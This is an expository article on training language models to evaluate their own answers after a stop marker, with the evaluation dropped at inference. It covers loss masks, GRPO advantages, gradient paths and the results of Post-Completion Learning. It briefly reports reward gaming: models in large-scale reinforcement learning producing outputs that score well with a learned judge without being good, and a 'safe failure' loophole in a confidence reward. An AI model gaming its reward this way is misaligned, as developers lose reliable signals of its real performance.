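# Training language models to evaluate their own answers, with the evaluation left out at inference

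## What self-evaluation during training is

Self-evaluation during training is a method for training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. After answering a question, the model writes an assessment of its answer and predicts the score the answer will get. Developers train it on both the answer and the assessment. When people later use the model, it stops after the answer, so it spends no time on the assessment. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models*, and other groups tried variants in 2025 and 2026. Most of these groups hope that practice at judging answers will also improve the answers.

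Take the question "What is 17 × 24?" During training, the model might write this:

> 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so 17 × 24 is 408.
>
> *(stop marker)*
>
> 408 ÷ 24 is 17, so the answer is correct. Predicted score: 1.

The user of the finished model gets only this:

> 17 × 20 is 340, and 17 × 4 is 68. Together they make 408. The answer is 408.

The *answer* is everything the model writes in response to the user's question, including the working. The *evaluation* is the text or score the model produces about its finished answer. The *verdict* is the decisive part of the evaluation, which is the predicted 1 here and a word such as "correct" or "unsafe" in other experiments. The *stop marker* separates the answer from the evaluation. An evaluation is *dropped* if developers train the model to produce it but the deployed system never generates it. It is *kept* if the deployed system does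 generate it, in order to select, withhold or revise an answer.

If the model had mistakenly written 398, a good evaluation would have ended with a predicted score of 0. A training program can reward that correct prediction even though the answer is wrong.

### Tokens, losses and masks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one, appends it and repeats. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the probability of a whole text of T tokens is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

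$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to reduce a *loss*. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11.

The program running a language model normally stops generating text when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token, but a developer can set it to stop at a different marker. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) note in *FABSVer*, a method for mathematics, that the tag that opens their model's evaluation can serve as the end-of-sequence token. The developer can then include the evaluation or leave it out without altering the model.

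In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model further on example questions with target answers, using the same next-token loss. They mask the questions because they don't want the model to learn to write users' questions. Masking multiplies each token's loss by 1 or 0 before summing the losses, with 0 for the question tokens. These tokens stay in the context and influence later predictions, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

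In self-evaluation training, the loss mask determines which skill an example teaches. The model learns to answer if the mask has 1s only on the answer, and to evaluate a given answer if it has 1s only on the evaluation. In the second case the answer can be wrong, because no loss trains the model to reproduce it. Both kinds of example change the same weights, so training on evaluations could also change the model's answers. An objective that developers add for its effect on the main task is called an *auxiliary loss*.

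### Rewards and the GRPO formula

SFT needs a text to copy, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only a way to check the result. The literature calls the model in training the *policy* and treats it as a probability distribution over outputs. For each question, the policy produces several complete outputs, or *rollouts*. A *verifier*, a program that checks answers against a reference, then scores them using a *reward rule*, a stated procedure for assigning rewards. In Lambert's example, the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and the verifier extracts the final number and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the rule usually runs the model's program against a set of tests.

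Developers can train a model to evaluate its answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning. In SFT, the model learns to copy evaluations written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own evaluations, and the training program rewards correct verdicts regardless of wording. A *consistency reward* is a reward for correctly predicting the score that the reward rules give. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), which uses both methods in turn, describes imitation as "only a proxy objective" because a model can learn to sound like its teacher without reaching correct verdicts.

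Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question GRPO samples a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives rollout i the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. Suppose four rollouts for 17 × 24 end in 408, 398, 408 and 418. Their rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0. The mean is 0.5, and every reward lies exactly 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and an incorrect one (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The four advantages are +1, −1, +1, −1. The update makes the tokens of the two correct rollouts more probable and those of the other two less probable.

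An older method, PPO, estimates the expected reward with a second network about as large as the policy. Using the group average instead saves the memory that network would need, but it requires more sampling. DeepSeekMath drew 64 outputs per question.

Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the one success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Lambert reports a proposal to leave the division out for this reason, but adds that rare successes on hard questions may be the ones worth reinforcing strongly.

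When all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) does, so that the result is 0 rather than undefined. The model learns nothing from such a group. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on software repair, points out that this is true even when the attempts differ greatly in quality.

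If four sampled answers are all correct, they earn the same reward, but a reward for the verdict can break the tie when one of the four verdicts is wrong. However, GRPO applies a single advantage to every token of a rollout, so the wrong verdict also makes the correct answer before it less likely, unless developers treat the answer and the verdict separately.

### Who scores the answer, and when

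*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, sorts methods by where the reward comes from (people, rules, a trained model or the model itself) and when it is used (during training, during generation or after the output is complete). Three of these types of method are easy to confuse because they all involve assessing an answer.

One arrangement uses an outside scorer during training. A verifier is enough where a rule can determine the reward. Helpfulness and safety have no such rule, so developers use a *judge*, a separate model that scores or criticises answers. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, built one judge from 66,000 pairs of responses for helpfulness and another from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It did not use learned judges for mathematics and code because it had found that, in large-scale reinforcement learning, models come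 to produce outputs that score well without being good, and retraining the judge to keep up takes computing power. Even for general questions, it used the preference judges only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. This arrangement adds work during training, when developers must build the judge and run it on every rollout, but none at inference, when the judge is not used.

In methods that drop the evaluation at inference, the policy learns during training to score its own answer. Training usually still needs an outside scorer to check whether the predicted score was right, so the self-evaluation is extra computation. When each check is a separate pass through the model, Pan and colleagues count N·k·(1 + m) passes for N questions, k solutions to each and m checks of each solution, compared with N·k without checks. A thousand questions with eight solutions each and one check per solution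 would need 16,000 passes instead of 8,000.

Their own method writes the evaluation in the same output as the answer, which keeps the number of outputs at N·k but makes each one longer. Training took 98 GPU-hours for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 244 for one with 7 billion, compared with 192 and 384 for RISE, an earlier method with separate checks. Both methods train evaluations, and the comparison has no run without them, so we can't tell from it how much compute the evaluation itself adds. When the evaluation is left out at inference, the marker is the only addition.

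*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses self-evaluation less directly. It asks the model several times, in separate queries, whether each answer will succeed, and takes the majority vote. When the vote is wrong, the update for that answer counts double by default. The model gets no reward for predicting well. Each query takes one extra pass, again only in training.

The remaining arrangement, the kept evaluation, uses the evaluation after deployment to select, abstain or revise. It may need no training if a prompt is enough to make the model criticise its answer. Instead, every query takes extra computation, first for the critique and then for whatever follows from it, such as a second draft. Lambert calls spending more computation during generation to get better results "inference-time scaling".

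Reasoning models are harder to classify because they check their work before they finish. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, would write "Wait" in the middle of a solution and go back over its steps. By the definitions above, this checking is part of the answer. The user pays for its tokens, and cutting the output at a stop marker would not remove it.

### Better verdicts and better answers

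Many of these experiments mix two questions, whether the model becomes a better evaluator and whether its answers improve when it generates no evaluation. Researchers answer the first by comparing the model's verdicts with a verifier's. Answering the second requires comparing the accuracy of the model's answers, cut at the stop marker, with that of a model trained the same way but without the evaluation. Keeping the evaluation at inference can make the two effects hard to separate. For example, if the system samples ten answers and shows the one with the best predicted score, accuracy may rise even though the typical answer is no better than before.

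In the results of Pan and colleagues, a model's verdicts on its own answers improved far more than the answers themselves. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning on answers alone gave 26.8 percent correct verdicts and 24.0 percent correct answers. Their method raised verdict accuracy by 53 points to 79.8 percent and answer accuracy by 2.6 points to 26.6 percent. Not all of the 2.6 points comes from evaluating, because the method also periodically resets the reference copy of the model that limits how far training may drift. Without those resets, answer accuracy was 25.6 percent, 1.6 points above the answers-only baseline, which was taken from another group's paper.

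The 79.8 percent verdict accuracy also needs careful interpretation. A model that answers 26.6 percent of questions correctly could get 73.4 percent of its verdicts right by calling every answer wrong, and 79.8 is only about six points higher. The baseline's verdict accuracy of 26.8 percent is close to its share of correct answers, as one would expect if it called almost every answer correct. The model's skill is clearer on MATH500, the easiest benchmark, where 56.8 percent of its answers were correct. Giving the same verdict every time could have scored at most 56.8 percent there, and the model's verdicts scored 81.0. A common remedy in training is *label balancing*, which uses equal numbers of good and bad answers so that a constant verdict is right only half the time.

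Zhang and colleagues also report prediction errors and accuracy separately. On science questions, 34.2 percent of the answers that the model predicted would succeed were failures at the end of ordinary training. With extra weight on wrongly predicted rollouts, that share fell to 20.9 percent in the best run, and average accuracy rose from 63.0 to 65.7. But a control labelled "Random", which apparently put the same extra weight on rollouts picked by chance, reached an accuracy of 65.4 while 33.3 percent of its predicted successes still failed. Targeting the wrongly predicted rollouts therefore improved the model's predictions but probably did little to improve its answers.

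*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Models trained only to check solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. At the smallest size, 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained to check solutions did better on every benchmark.

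## Why the evaluation can be left out when the model is used

Because the probability of each token depends only on the tokens before it, the product of next-token probabilities splits at the stop marker:

$$p(\text{answer}, \text{evaluation} \mid \text{question}) = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) \times p(\text{evaluation} \mid \text{question}, \text{answer})$$

The probability that the model gives a certain answer, whatever evaluation follows, is the sum of p(answer, evaluation | question) over all possible evaluations. Given the answer, the probabilities of the evaluations sum to 1, so the total is p(answer | question). A system that stops at the marker draws its answers from exactly this distribution, and so does one that lets the model write the evaluation and then deletes it.

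Suppose a trained model answers "What is 17 × 24?" with 408 in 80 percent of cases and with 398 in the rest. It calls 408 correct 90 percent of the time and 398 correct 60 percent of the time. Multiplying gives the joint probabilities:

| Answer | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "incorrect" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 398 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

If the system stops at the marker, users see 408 in 80 percent of cases. If it shows only the answers that the model evaluates as correct, 408 makes up 0.72 / 0.84, or about 86 percent, of the answers users see. The extra six percentage points come from selecting answers by their evaluations, so a system that does this has to keep the evaluation.

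If a model learned to write an explanation before its answer, the answer would depend on the explanation, and a developer could not simply skip it. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) compared this order with the reverse in small models that learned from a larger model's explanations. The models that learned to explain after answering did better than those that explained first, and they did not have to write the explanation when used.

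The factorisation compares two ways of running the same trained model, not a model trained on evaluations with one trained without them. If training on evaluations improves a model that skips them at inference, the improvement must come from changes that training made to the weights.

### Conditions for the argument

Generation has to stop at the marker between the answer and the evaluation. If the model omits the marker, users may see the evaluation, or a program that extracts the final result may take a number from the evaluation instead. A marker made of ordinary words could also appear inside an answer and cut it short, which a dedicated token makes unlikely. Fei and colleagues put their marker where the end-of-sequence token had been in the training answers, so the model learned to produce it where it would otherwise have stopped. They also rewarded outputs that contained all the required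 parts, and this reward soon came close to its maximum.

The evaluation can be left out only if nothing after the marker affects which answer the user gets. Selecting or rewriting answers based on their evaluations breaks this condition, as in the example above. Beam search can also break it, though less obviously. It generates text by keeping several partial outputs and returns the one with the highest total probability. If that total includes the evaluation's tokens, an answer can be chosen because its evaluation was easy to predict.

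### How the evaluation's loss reaches the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer computes a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, for each token at each of its layers. The computation for one token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the hidden states of an answer are the same whether or not an evaluation follows. During training, however, the loss on the evaluation can change the weights that compute them:

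1. To predict an evaluation token, the model uses *attention*, an operation that combines information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. These include the tokens of the answer, since otherwise the verdict could not depend on it.
2. The training program computes the loss on the evaluation token.
3. It then works backwards through the network to find the *gradient*, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight. This calculation passes through attention to the answer's hidden states, and from there to the weights that produced them.
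4. The update changes those weights, and the model uses them the next time it writes an answer.

A loss mask on the answer tokens leaves this path intact. It removes those tokens' own losses, but the evaluation's loss still depends on their hidden states.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient in a way that makes the path visible. They imagine that every position i has its own copy θᵢ of the weights, all with equal values. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, the full gradient is

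$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with j greater than i give the effect of a later loss on an earlier computation. Now let A be the positions of the question and answer, and E the positions from the marker onwards, where the model predicts the evaluation. If the mask keeps only the evaluation's loss, the gradient becomes

$$\sum_{j \in E} \Big( \sum_{i \in A} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j + \sum_{i \in E,\; i \le j} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j \Big)$$

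The sum over A is the path through attention. It can change how the model represents the question as well as the answer. The sum over E affects answers for a simpler reason: the model has only one set of weights, so whatever it learns at evaluation positions also applies at answer positions. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call these two influences *pre-caching* and *circuit sharing*. They also switch each of them off in training. They block gradients through attention, or use one set of weights up to a chosen position and another set after it. Applied at the stop marker, these changes would have the following effects:

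| Weights for answer and evaluation | Gradient through attention | How the evaluation's loss can change the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Open | Through attention and through the common weights |
| Same | Blocked | Through the common weights only |
| Separate | Open | Through attention only |
| Separate | Blocked | Not at all |

Some methods predict a score with a separate *output head*, a small final layer that turns a hidden state into a prediction. The head has its own weights, but it sits on top of layers that the answer also uses, and the gradient from its loss normally changes those layers too. If the developer stops the gradient from reaching the shared layers, only the head learns and the answers stay the same.

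To prove that their training converges, Fei and colleagues assume that the marker naturally separates the weights, with little overlap between those that the reasoning loss mainly affects and those that the evaluation loss mainly affects. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the points above. An ordinary transformer uses the same weights on both sides of the marker, and if the overlap were small, learning to evaluate could hardly improve the answers, which is the purpose of the method. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict written feedback on its answers. They instead attribute the benefit to a representation that both tasks share.

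Reinforcement learning can add a more direct route, because a reward for the evaluation may also fall on the answer's tokens.

### A model with one weight

A model with a single weight w shows how training on the evaluation can either help or harm the answer. Let the probability of a correct answer be σ(w), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Let the probability of the right evaluation be σ(bw), where the constant b determines how the evaluation depends on the weight. We start at w = 0.5 and train only on the evaluation, with the loss −ln σ(bw). One step with a learning rate of 1 gives

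$$w_{\text{new}} = w + b\,(1 - \sigma(bw))$$

For b = 1, the new weight is 0.5 + (1 − 0.622) = 0.878. For b = −1, it is 0.5 − (1 − 0.378) = −0.122. For b = 0, it stays at 0.5.

| b | Right evaluation, before and after | Correct answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 → 0.71 | 0.62 → 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| −1 | 0.38 → 0.53 | 0.62 → 0.47 |

With b = −1, the model becomes a better evaluator and a worse answerer in the same step.

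Training on the evaluation can make a correct answer less likely even when the model is trained on the answer at the same time. With b = −1, the answer's loss raises w by 0.378 and the evaluation's loss lowers it by 0.622, so w ends at 0.255 and the probability of a correct answer falls to 0.56. The probability rises only if the developer multiplies the evaluation's loss by less than about 0.61, and even then it rises less than it would without the evaluation.

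For a model with many weights and a small learning rate η, the change in the answer's loss after a step on the evaluation is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{answer}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{answer}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{evaluation}}$$

The evaluation helps when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, so that their product is positive. The method does not guarantee this, and the sign may differ between questions or change during training. Fei and colleagues also argue from information theory that evaluations add a training signal that the answers alone do not contain. This is plausible, but the extra signal is also present when b = −1, so experiments are needed to show whether it improves the answers.

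### Reward prediction in game-playing agents

A network can be trained to make a prediction only for the effect that training has on the rest of the network. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) to train UNREAL, an agent that learned to play video games from the images on the screen. In many games the agent rarely scores, so it is slow to learn what to look for from the score alone. They therefore gave it extra tasks.

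One of these tasks was to predict from three consecutive frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. The reward predictor had its own output layers but shared the image-processing layers with the part of the agent that chose actions. The researchers write that the predictor was "not used for anything other than shaping the features of the agent". They could therefore train it on equal numbers of rewarded and unrewarded moments without distorting the agent's estimates of how well it was doing.

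In the other two tasks, the agent learned how to change the pixels in different parts of the screen and practised estimating future rewards on stored experience. On 13 levels of a three-dimensional game environment called Labyrinth, the agent with all three tasks reached 87 percent of human performance on average, compared with 54 percent for the same agent without them. It needed about a tenth of the experience to match the plain agent's best result. The 33-point gain came from the three tasks together, although Jaderberg and colleagues report that each helped when added alone.

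They also found that one auxiliary task did harm. Training the agent to reconstruct the image on its screen sped up learning at first but led to lower final scores than using no extra task. They think reconstruction trained the network on irrelevant parts of the image, since objects that give rewards are rarely in view. A loss on written evaluations might carry a similar risk if most of its tokens concern wording and format and few concern whether the answer is right.

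UNREAL is a precedent for the training principle, but its agent predicted the next reward in a game from recent images rather than explaining what was wrong with its own finished work.

### Do later tokens shape earlier hidden states?

Every transformer has the path through attention, but we can't infer from this how much training uses it. Wu and colleagues tested this for ordinary text. They considered two explanations for why hidden states often contain information about tokens several places ahead. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful later, even if it is useless at that position. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the model computes only what it needs at the current position, and this happens to be useful later too.

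To separate them, they trained *myopic* models, in which each position can still use the hidden states of earlier positions, but its loss cannot send gradients to those states.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which the model received a random number x at each position. With probability p, it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers, and otherwise it repeated the current one. Computing sin(10x) for the current number did not help with the current output but saved work later. The normally trained models computed it anyway. Even with p = 0.01, when there is a 90 percent chance that no later output will need a given sine, the normal model reached an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

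In natural language the effect was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. When the researchers removed all information from earlier positions, the loss rose to 5.33. The myopic model thus kept most of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In the larger Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more.

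If the breadcrumbs hypothesis also generally held for evaluations, the states that produced an answer would already contain most of what the model needs to judge it. The evaluation's loss would then change those states little.

Rofin and colleagues found a larger gap. Their small models, trained on simple children's stories, reached a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. Part of the difference between the two studies may come from how each blocked the gradient. In Wu and colleagues' version, later losses can still train the weights that prepare earlier states for attention. Rofin and colleagues cut the gradient after that step, which prevents this. Their myopic models still represented grammatical features such as parts of speech about as well as the normal ones.

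One of Rofin and colleagues' artificial tasks resembles an answer followed by an evaluation. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed the letter A in the first half. To predict the second half, a two-layer model has to record, throughout the first half, whether the preceding token was an A. That record is useless for predicting random tokens, so only the loss on the second half trains the model to make it. Models trained normally made the record, but when Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradient through attention, the models could not learn the task at all.

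They also estimated how much each path contributed in a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that were irrelevant to the next move, the 95 percent interval for the influence of circuit sharing was 2.9 to 9.9, compared with 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching and −4.7 to 2.7 for the immediate prediction, which had no clear influence. The shared weights probably mattered more than attention in this small model. If the same is true of self-evaluation, blocking the gradient through attention would leave much of the effect on answers.

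Distance may matter too, since an evaluation can begin hundreds of tokens after the start of the answer. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), how far ahead hidden states contain information about later tokens depends on the task. They mainly contained information about the next few tokens in text generated from a formal grammar, but also held a good deal about more distant tokens in a path-finding task.

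Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, argue that predicting the next token and storing information for later ones interfere with each other when a single hidden state has to do both. They built a transformer that processes each token in two steps. One step stores information for later positions, and the other predicts the next token and is soon discarded. This lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068 at five model sizes from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

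The extra step also gives the model more computation, so the experiment included a control with the same step but without the separation. At the largest size, the control improved the loss by 0.048, compared with 0.068 for the separated model, so only about 0.02 of the gain comes from keeping the two roles apart. The competition seems real but modest, at least in ordinary text. This suggests that in self-evaluation, some of what the model stores for its verdict could make the answer worse.

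### Text after the answer in language models

Two experiments with language models come closer to self-evaluation, because they train on useful text that follows an answer. *Learn Beyond The Answer* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) added a "reflection" to each solution in a set of mathematics problems. A stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, wrote the reflections, which gave another way to solve the problem and then a generalised or harder version of it. The training loss covered both the solution and the reflection. At inference, generation stopped at the word "Reflection:".

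Training with reflections raised average accuracy on seven test sets from 40.2 to 47.0 percent for Mistral-7B and from 44.7 to 52.3 percent for Gemma-7B. The models never wrote reflections during the tests, so the gains must have come from the weights. But the reflections contained no verdicts, and they included a good deal of extra mathematics from a stronger model. Adding new solutions written by GPT-4-turbo as separate training examples helped slightly more, bringing Mistral to 47.9 percent and Gemma to 55.2. A gain of this size therefore does not require placing the added material after the answer. However, adding reflections to those new solutions brought Mistral to 56.8 percent, while adding another round of new solutions brought it only to 51.7, so the reflections contributed something that more solutions did not.

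Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, built six training sets from correct outputs in which a reasoning model had kept checking its result. They cut the outputs after the first appearance of a result for one set, after the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with more checking contained fewer problems, from 6,754 in the set with the least checking to 3,405 in the set with the most.

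Averaged over two models, training on the most checking gave a final accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the least. The first result the model reached was already 3.75 points more accurate, and the checking that followed added only 0.3. Later text cannot change a result already written, so the 3.75 points must come from what the model learned in training. The models still wrote the checking during the tests, but the comparison shows that training on text that follows a result can improve the result.

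Kang and colleagues suggest that longer outputs expose the model to more varied ways of reasoning about the same problem. If they are right, the benefit does not depend on learning to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Showing that the verdicts in self-evaluation training help would require a control model trained on equally long and varied text without verdicts.

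## Post-Completion Learning, in which a model predicts its own reward after answering

Fei and colleagues at ByteDance published Post-Completion Learning (PCL) in July 2025. In PCL, a model copies evaluations from a stronger model and also earns a reward for predicting its own score. They tested it on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, using models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They also trained versions without parts of the method, which helps show where the gains come from.

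### Layout and training examples

Every PCL output has the same layout. The model reasons about the question, gives its final answer and writes the stop marker. After the marker it evaluates the answer in words and predicts the reward. For the multiplication from earlier, an output might look like this:

> Reasoning: 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. Together they make 408.
>
> Final answer: 408
>
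> *(stop marker)*
>
> Evaluation: The products and the sum are right, and every part is in its place.
>
> Predicted reward: accuracy 1, format 1

GPT-4.1, a much stronger model from OpenAI, wrote training examples in this layout. Fei and colleagues kept an example only if GPT-4.1 had correctly predicted its own accuracy, so an example with a wrong answer could stay in the training set if the predicted accuracy was 0.

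This filter removes false verdicts but doesn't balance the labels. GPT-4.1 probably solves most of these questions, so most of the remaining examples probably end with a prediction of full marks. A small model trained on them may learn to predict full marks for any answer it writes.

### Two losses for imitation

PCL divides supervised fine-tuning into two tracks, which differ in their loss masks. The reasoning track trains the model on the reasoning, the final answer and the stop marker. The evaluation track trains it on everything after the marker. With R for the token positions of the first part and E for those of the second, the losses are

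$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT-R}} = -\sum_{t \in R} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT-E}} = -\sum_{t \in E} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Examples with wrong answers are useful only in the evaluation track, whose mask is 0 on the answer.

Reinforcement learning runs alongside both tracks instead of following them, and the total loss is a plain sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PCL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT-R}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT-E}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

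Fei and colleagues used 1:1 ratios between the two tracks and between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning "for simplicity". They suggest that changing these ratios during training could work better.

### Accuracy, format and consistency rewards

In the reinforcement learning part, the model writes eight rollouts for each question, each with its own evaluation. The training program scores every rollout by these rules:

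- The accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.
- The format reward checks that the parts before and after the marker are all present.
- The consistency reward measures how close the predicted reward is to the one the rules gave.

Closeness here means the L1 distance, which is the absolute difference between two numbers. If the model predicts a single score r̂ and the true score is r, a natural form of the reward is

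$$R_{\text{con}} = 1 - |\hat{r} - r|$$

Fei and colleagues do not make clear how the distance combines several predicted scores. Suppose the model predicts 1 for accuracy and 1 for format, but the answer is wrong and the format is right. The differences are 1 and 0. Adding them gives a consistency reward of 0, while averaging them gives 0.5. Averaging would halve the penalty for misjudging the answer because it gives equal weight to the format, which is easy to predict.

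The L1 distance also favours extreme predictions. If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, predicting c earns an average reward of 0.7c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.4c, which is highest at c = 1. With a squared difference, the best prediction would be 0.7. PCL therefore trains the model to give a yes-or-no verdict even where the output format would allow a probability.

Fei and colleagues call their approach "white-box" reinforcement learning because the model learns to apply the reward rules, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model using only the score those rules produce.

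### One reward for two tasks

PCL adds the rewards together and uses the sum for the whole output. Consider four rollouts for 17 × 24. All have the right format, and the model predicts only its accuracy:

| Final answer | Verdict | Accuracy | Format | Consistency | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.41 |
| 398 | wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 408 | wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
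| 398 | right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 |

The mean total is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so a total of 3 gives an advantage of (3 − 2) / 0.71 = +1.41. Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by the number of rollouts minus one, which would change the outer advantages to ±1.22 and leave the middle two at zero.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the reward for the evaluation also affects how the answer is updated. The update doesn't make the correct answer in the third rollout more likely, because the model misjudged it. It also doesn't make the wrong answer in the second rollout less likely, because the model recognized that it was wrong. With the accuracy reward alone, the four advantages would have been +1, −1, +1 and −1.

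The size of the problem depends on the verdicts. Here are three other possibilities for a group with two right and two wrong answers:

| Verdicts | Totals for right answers | Totals for wrong answers | Advantages, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accurate | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | +1, −1 |
| Always "right" | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | +1, −1 |
| Always "wrong" | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the model judges every answer to a question correctly, or approves every one, the training signal for its answers is unchanged. If it rejects every one, right and wrong answers earn the same total reward, so reinforcement learning can't improve accuracy on that question until the model approves some answers.

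*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on models that use tools, describes the same tie for a reward based on squared differences. Under that reward, a right answer stated with zero confidence earns the same reward as a wrong answer stated with zero confidence, which the paper calls a "safe failure" loophole. One of its remedies multiplies the evaluation's reward by 1/3. In the four-rollout example, this changes the advantages to +1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and −1.26. Training now makes the misjudged correct answer more likely, though with half the advantage of the correct answer that the model judged correctly. Another remedy gives every correct answer a reward of at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0.

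*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines the more general problem of adding rewards before GRPO compares the rollouts. Two rollouts with totals of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two with totals of 0 and 2, although the second pair differs on both rewards. GDPO instead normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. This preserves more of the differences but doesn't break the tie between the second and third of the four rollouts here. After normalisation, accuracy gives +1, −1, +1, −1 and consistency gives +1, +1, −1, −1, so the sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2.

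They also discuss giving the model an easy reward only when it also gets a harder one. Applied to PCL, this would reward a correct verdict only if the answer was right. The model would then do best by predicting success every time, and it would never learn to find errors.

Other methods give the answer and the evaluation separate rewards. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used such a method to train Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, to state its confidence after each answer. When they gave both a shared reward instead, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 60.8 to 57.3 percent, and the mean gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy doubled from 0.128 to 0.258. Two of the benchmarks are contests with only 30 problems each, so the 3.5-point loss is imprecise, but it suggests that the problem in the four-rollout example can affect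 a real model.

Separating the rewards mainly prevented harm rather than improving performance. The separated method reached 60.8 percent, while ordinary GRPO, with no training on confidence, reached 60.4 percent.

### Results on three question sets

Fei and colleagues used GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps) and MathQA (a larger set of math word problems). They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama models, and measured the percentage of correct final answers when stopping generation at the marker. They compared the method with supervised fine-tuning alone and with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

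| Questions | Model | SFT | SFT, then RL | PCL | PCL minus SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 51.10 | 56.29 | 58.30 | +2.01 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2, 3B | 56.10 | 61.94 | 66.57 | +4.63 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5, 7B | 73.16 | 75.21 | 78.92 | +3.71 |
| StrategyQA | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 64.63 | 66.38 | 71.18 | +4.80 |
| StrategyQA | Qwen2.5, 7B | 69.00 | 69.87 | 74.24 | +4.37 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3.1, 8B | 73.36 | 75.41 | 79.91 | +4.50 |
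| MathQA | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 54.71 | 60.44 | 60.40 | −0.04 |
| MathQA | Qwen2.5, 7B | 72.73 | 74.81 | 78.02 | +3.21 |
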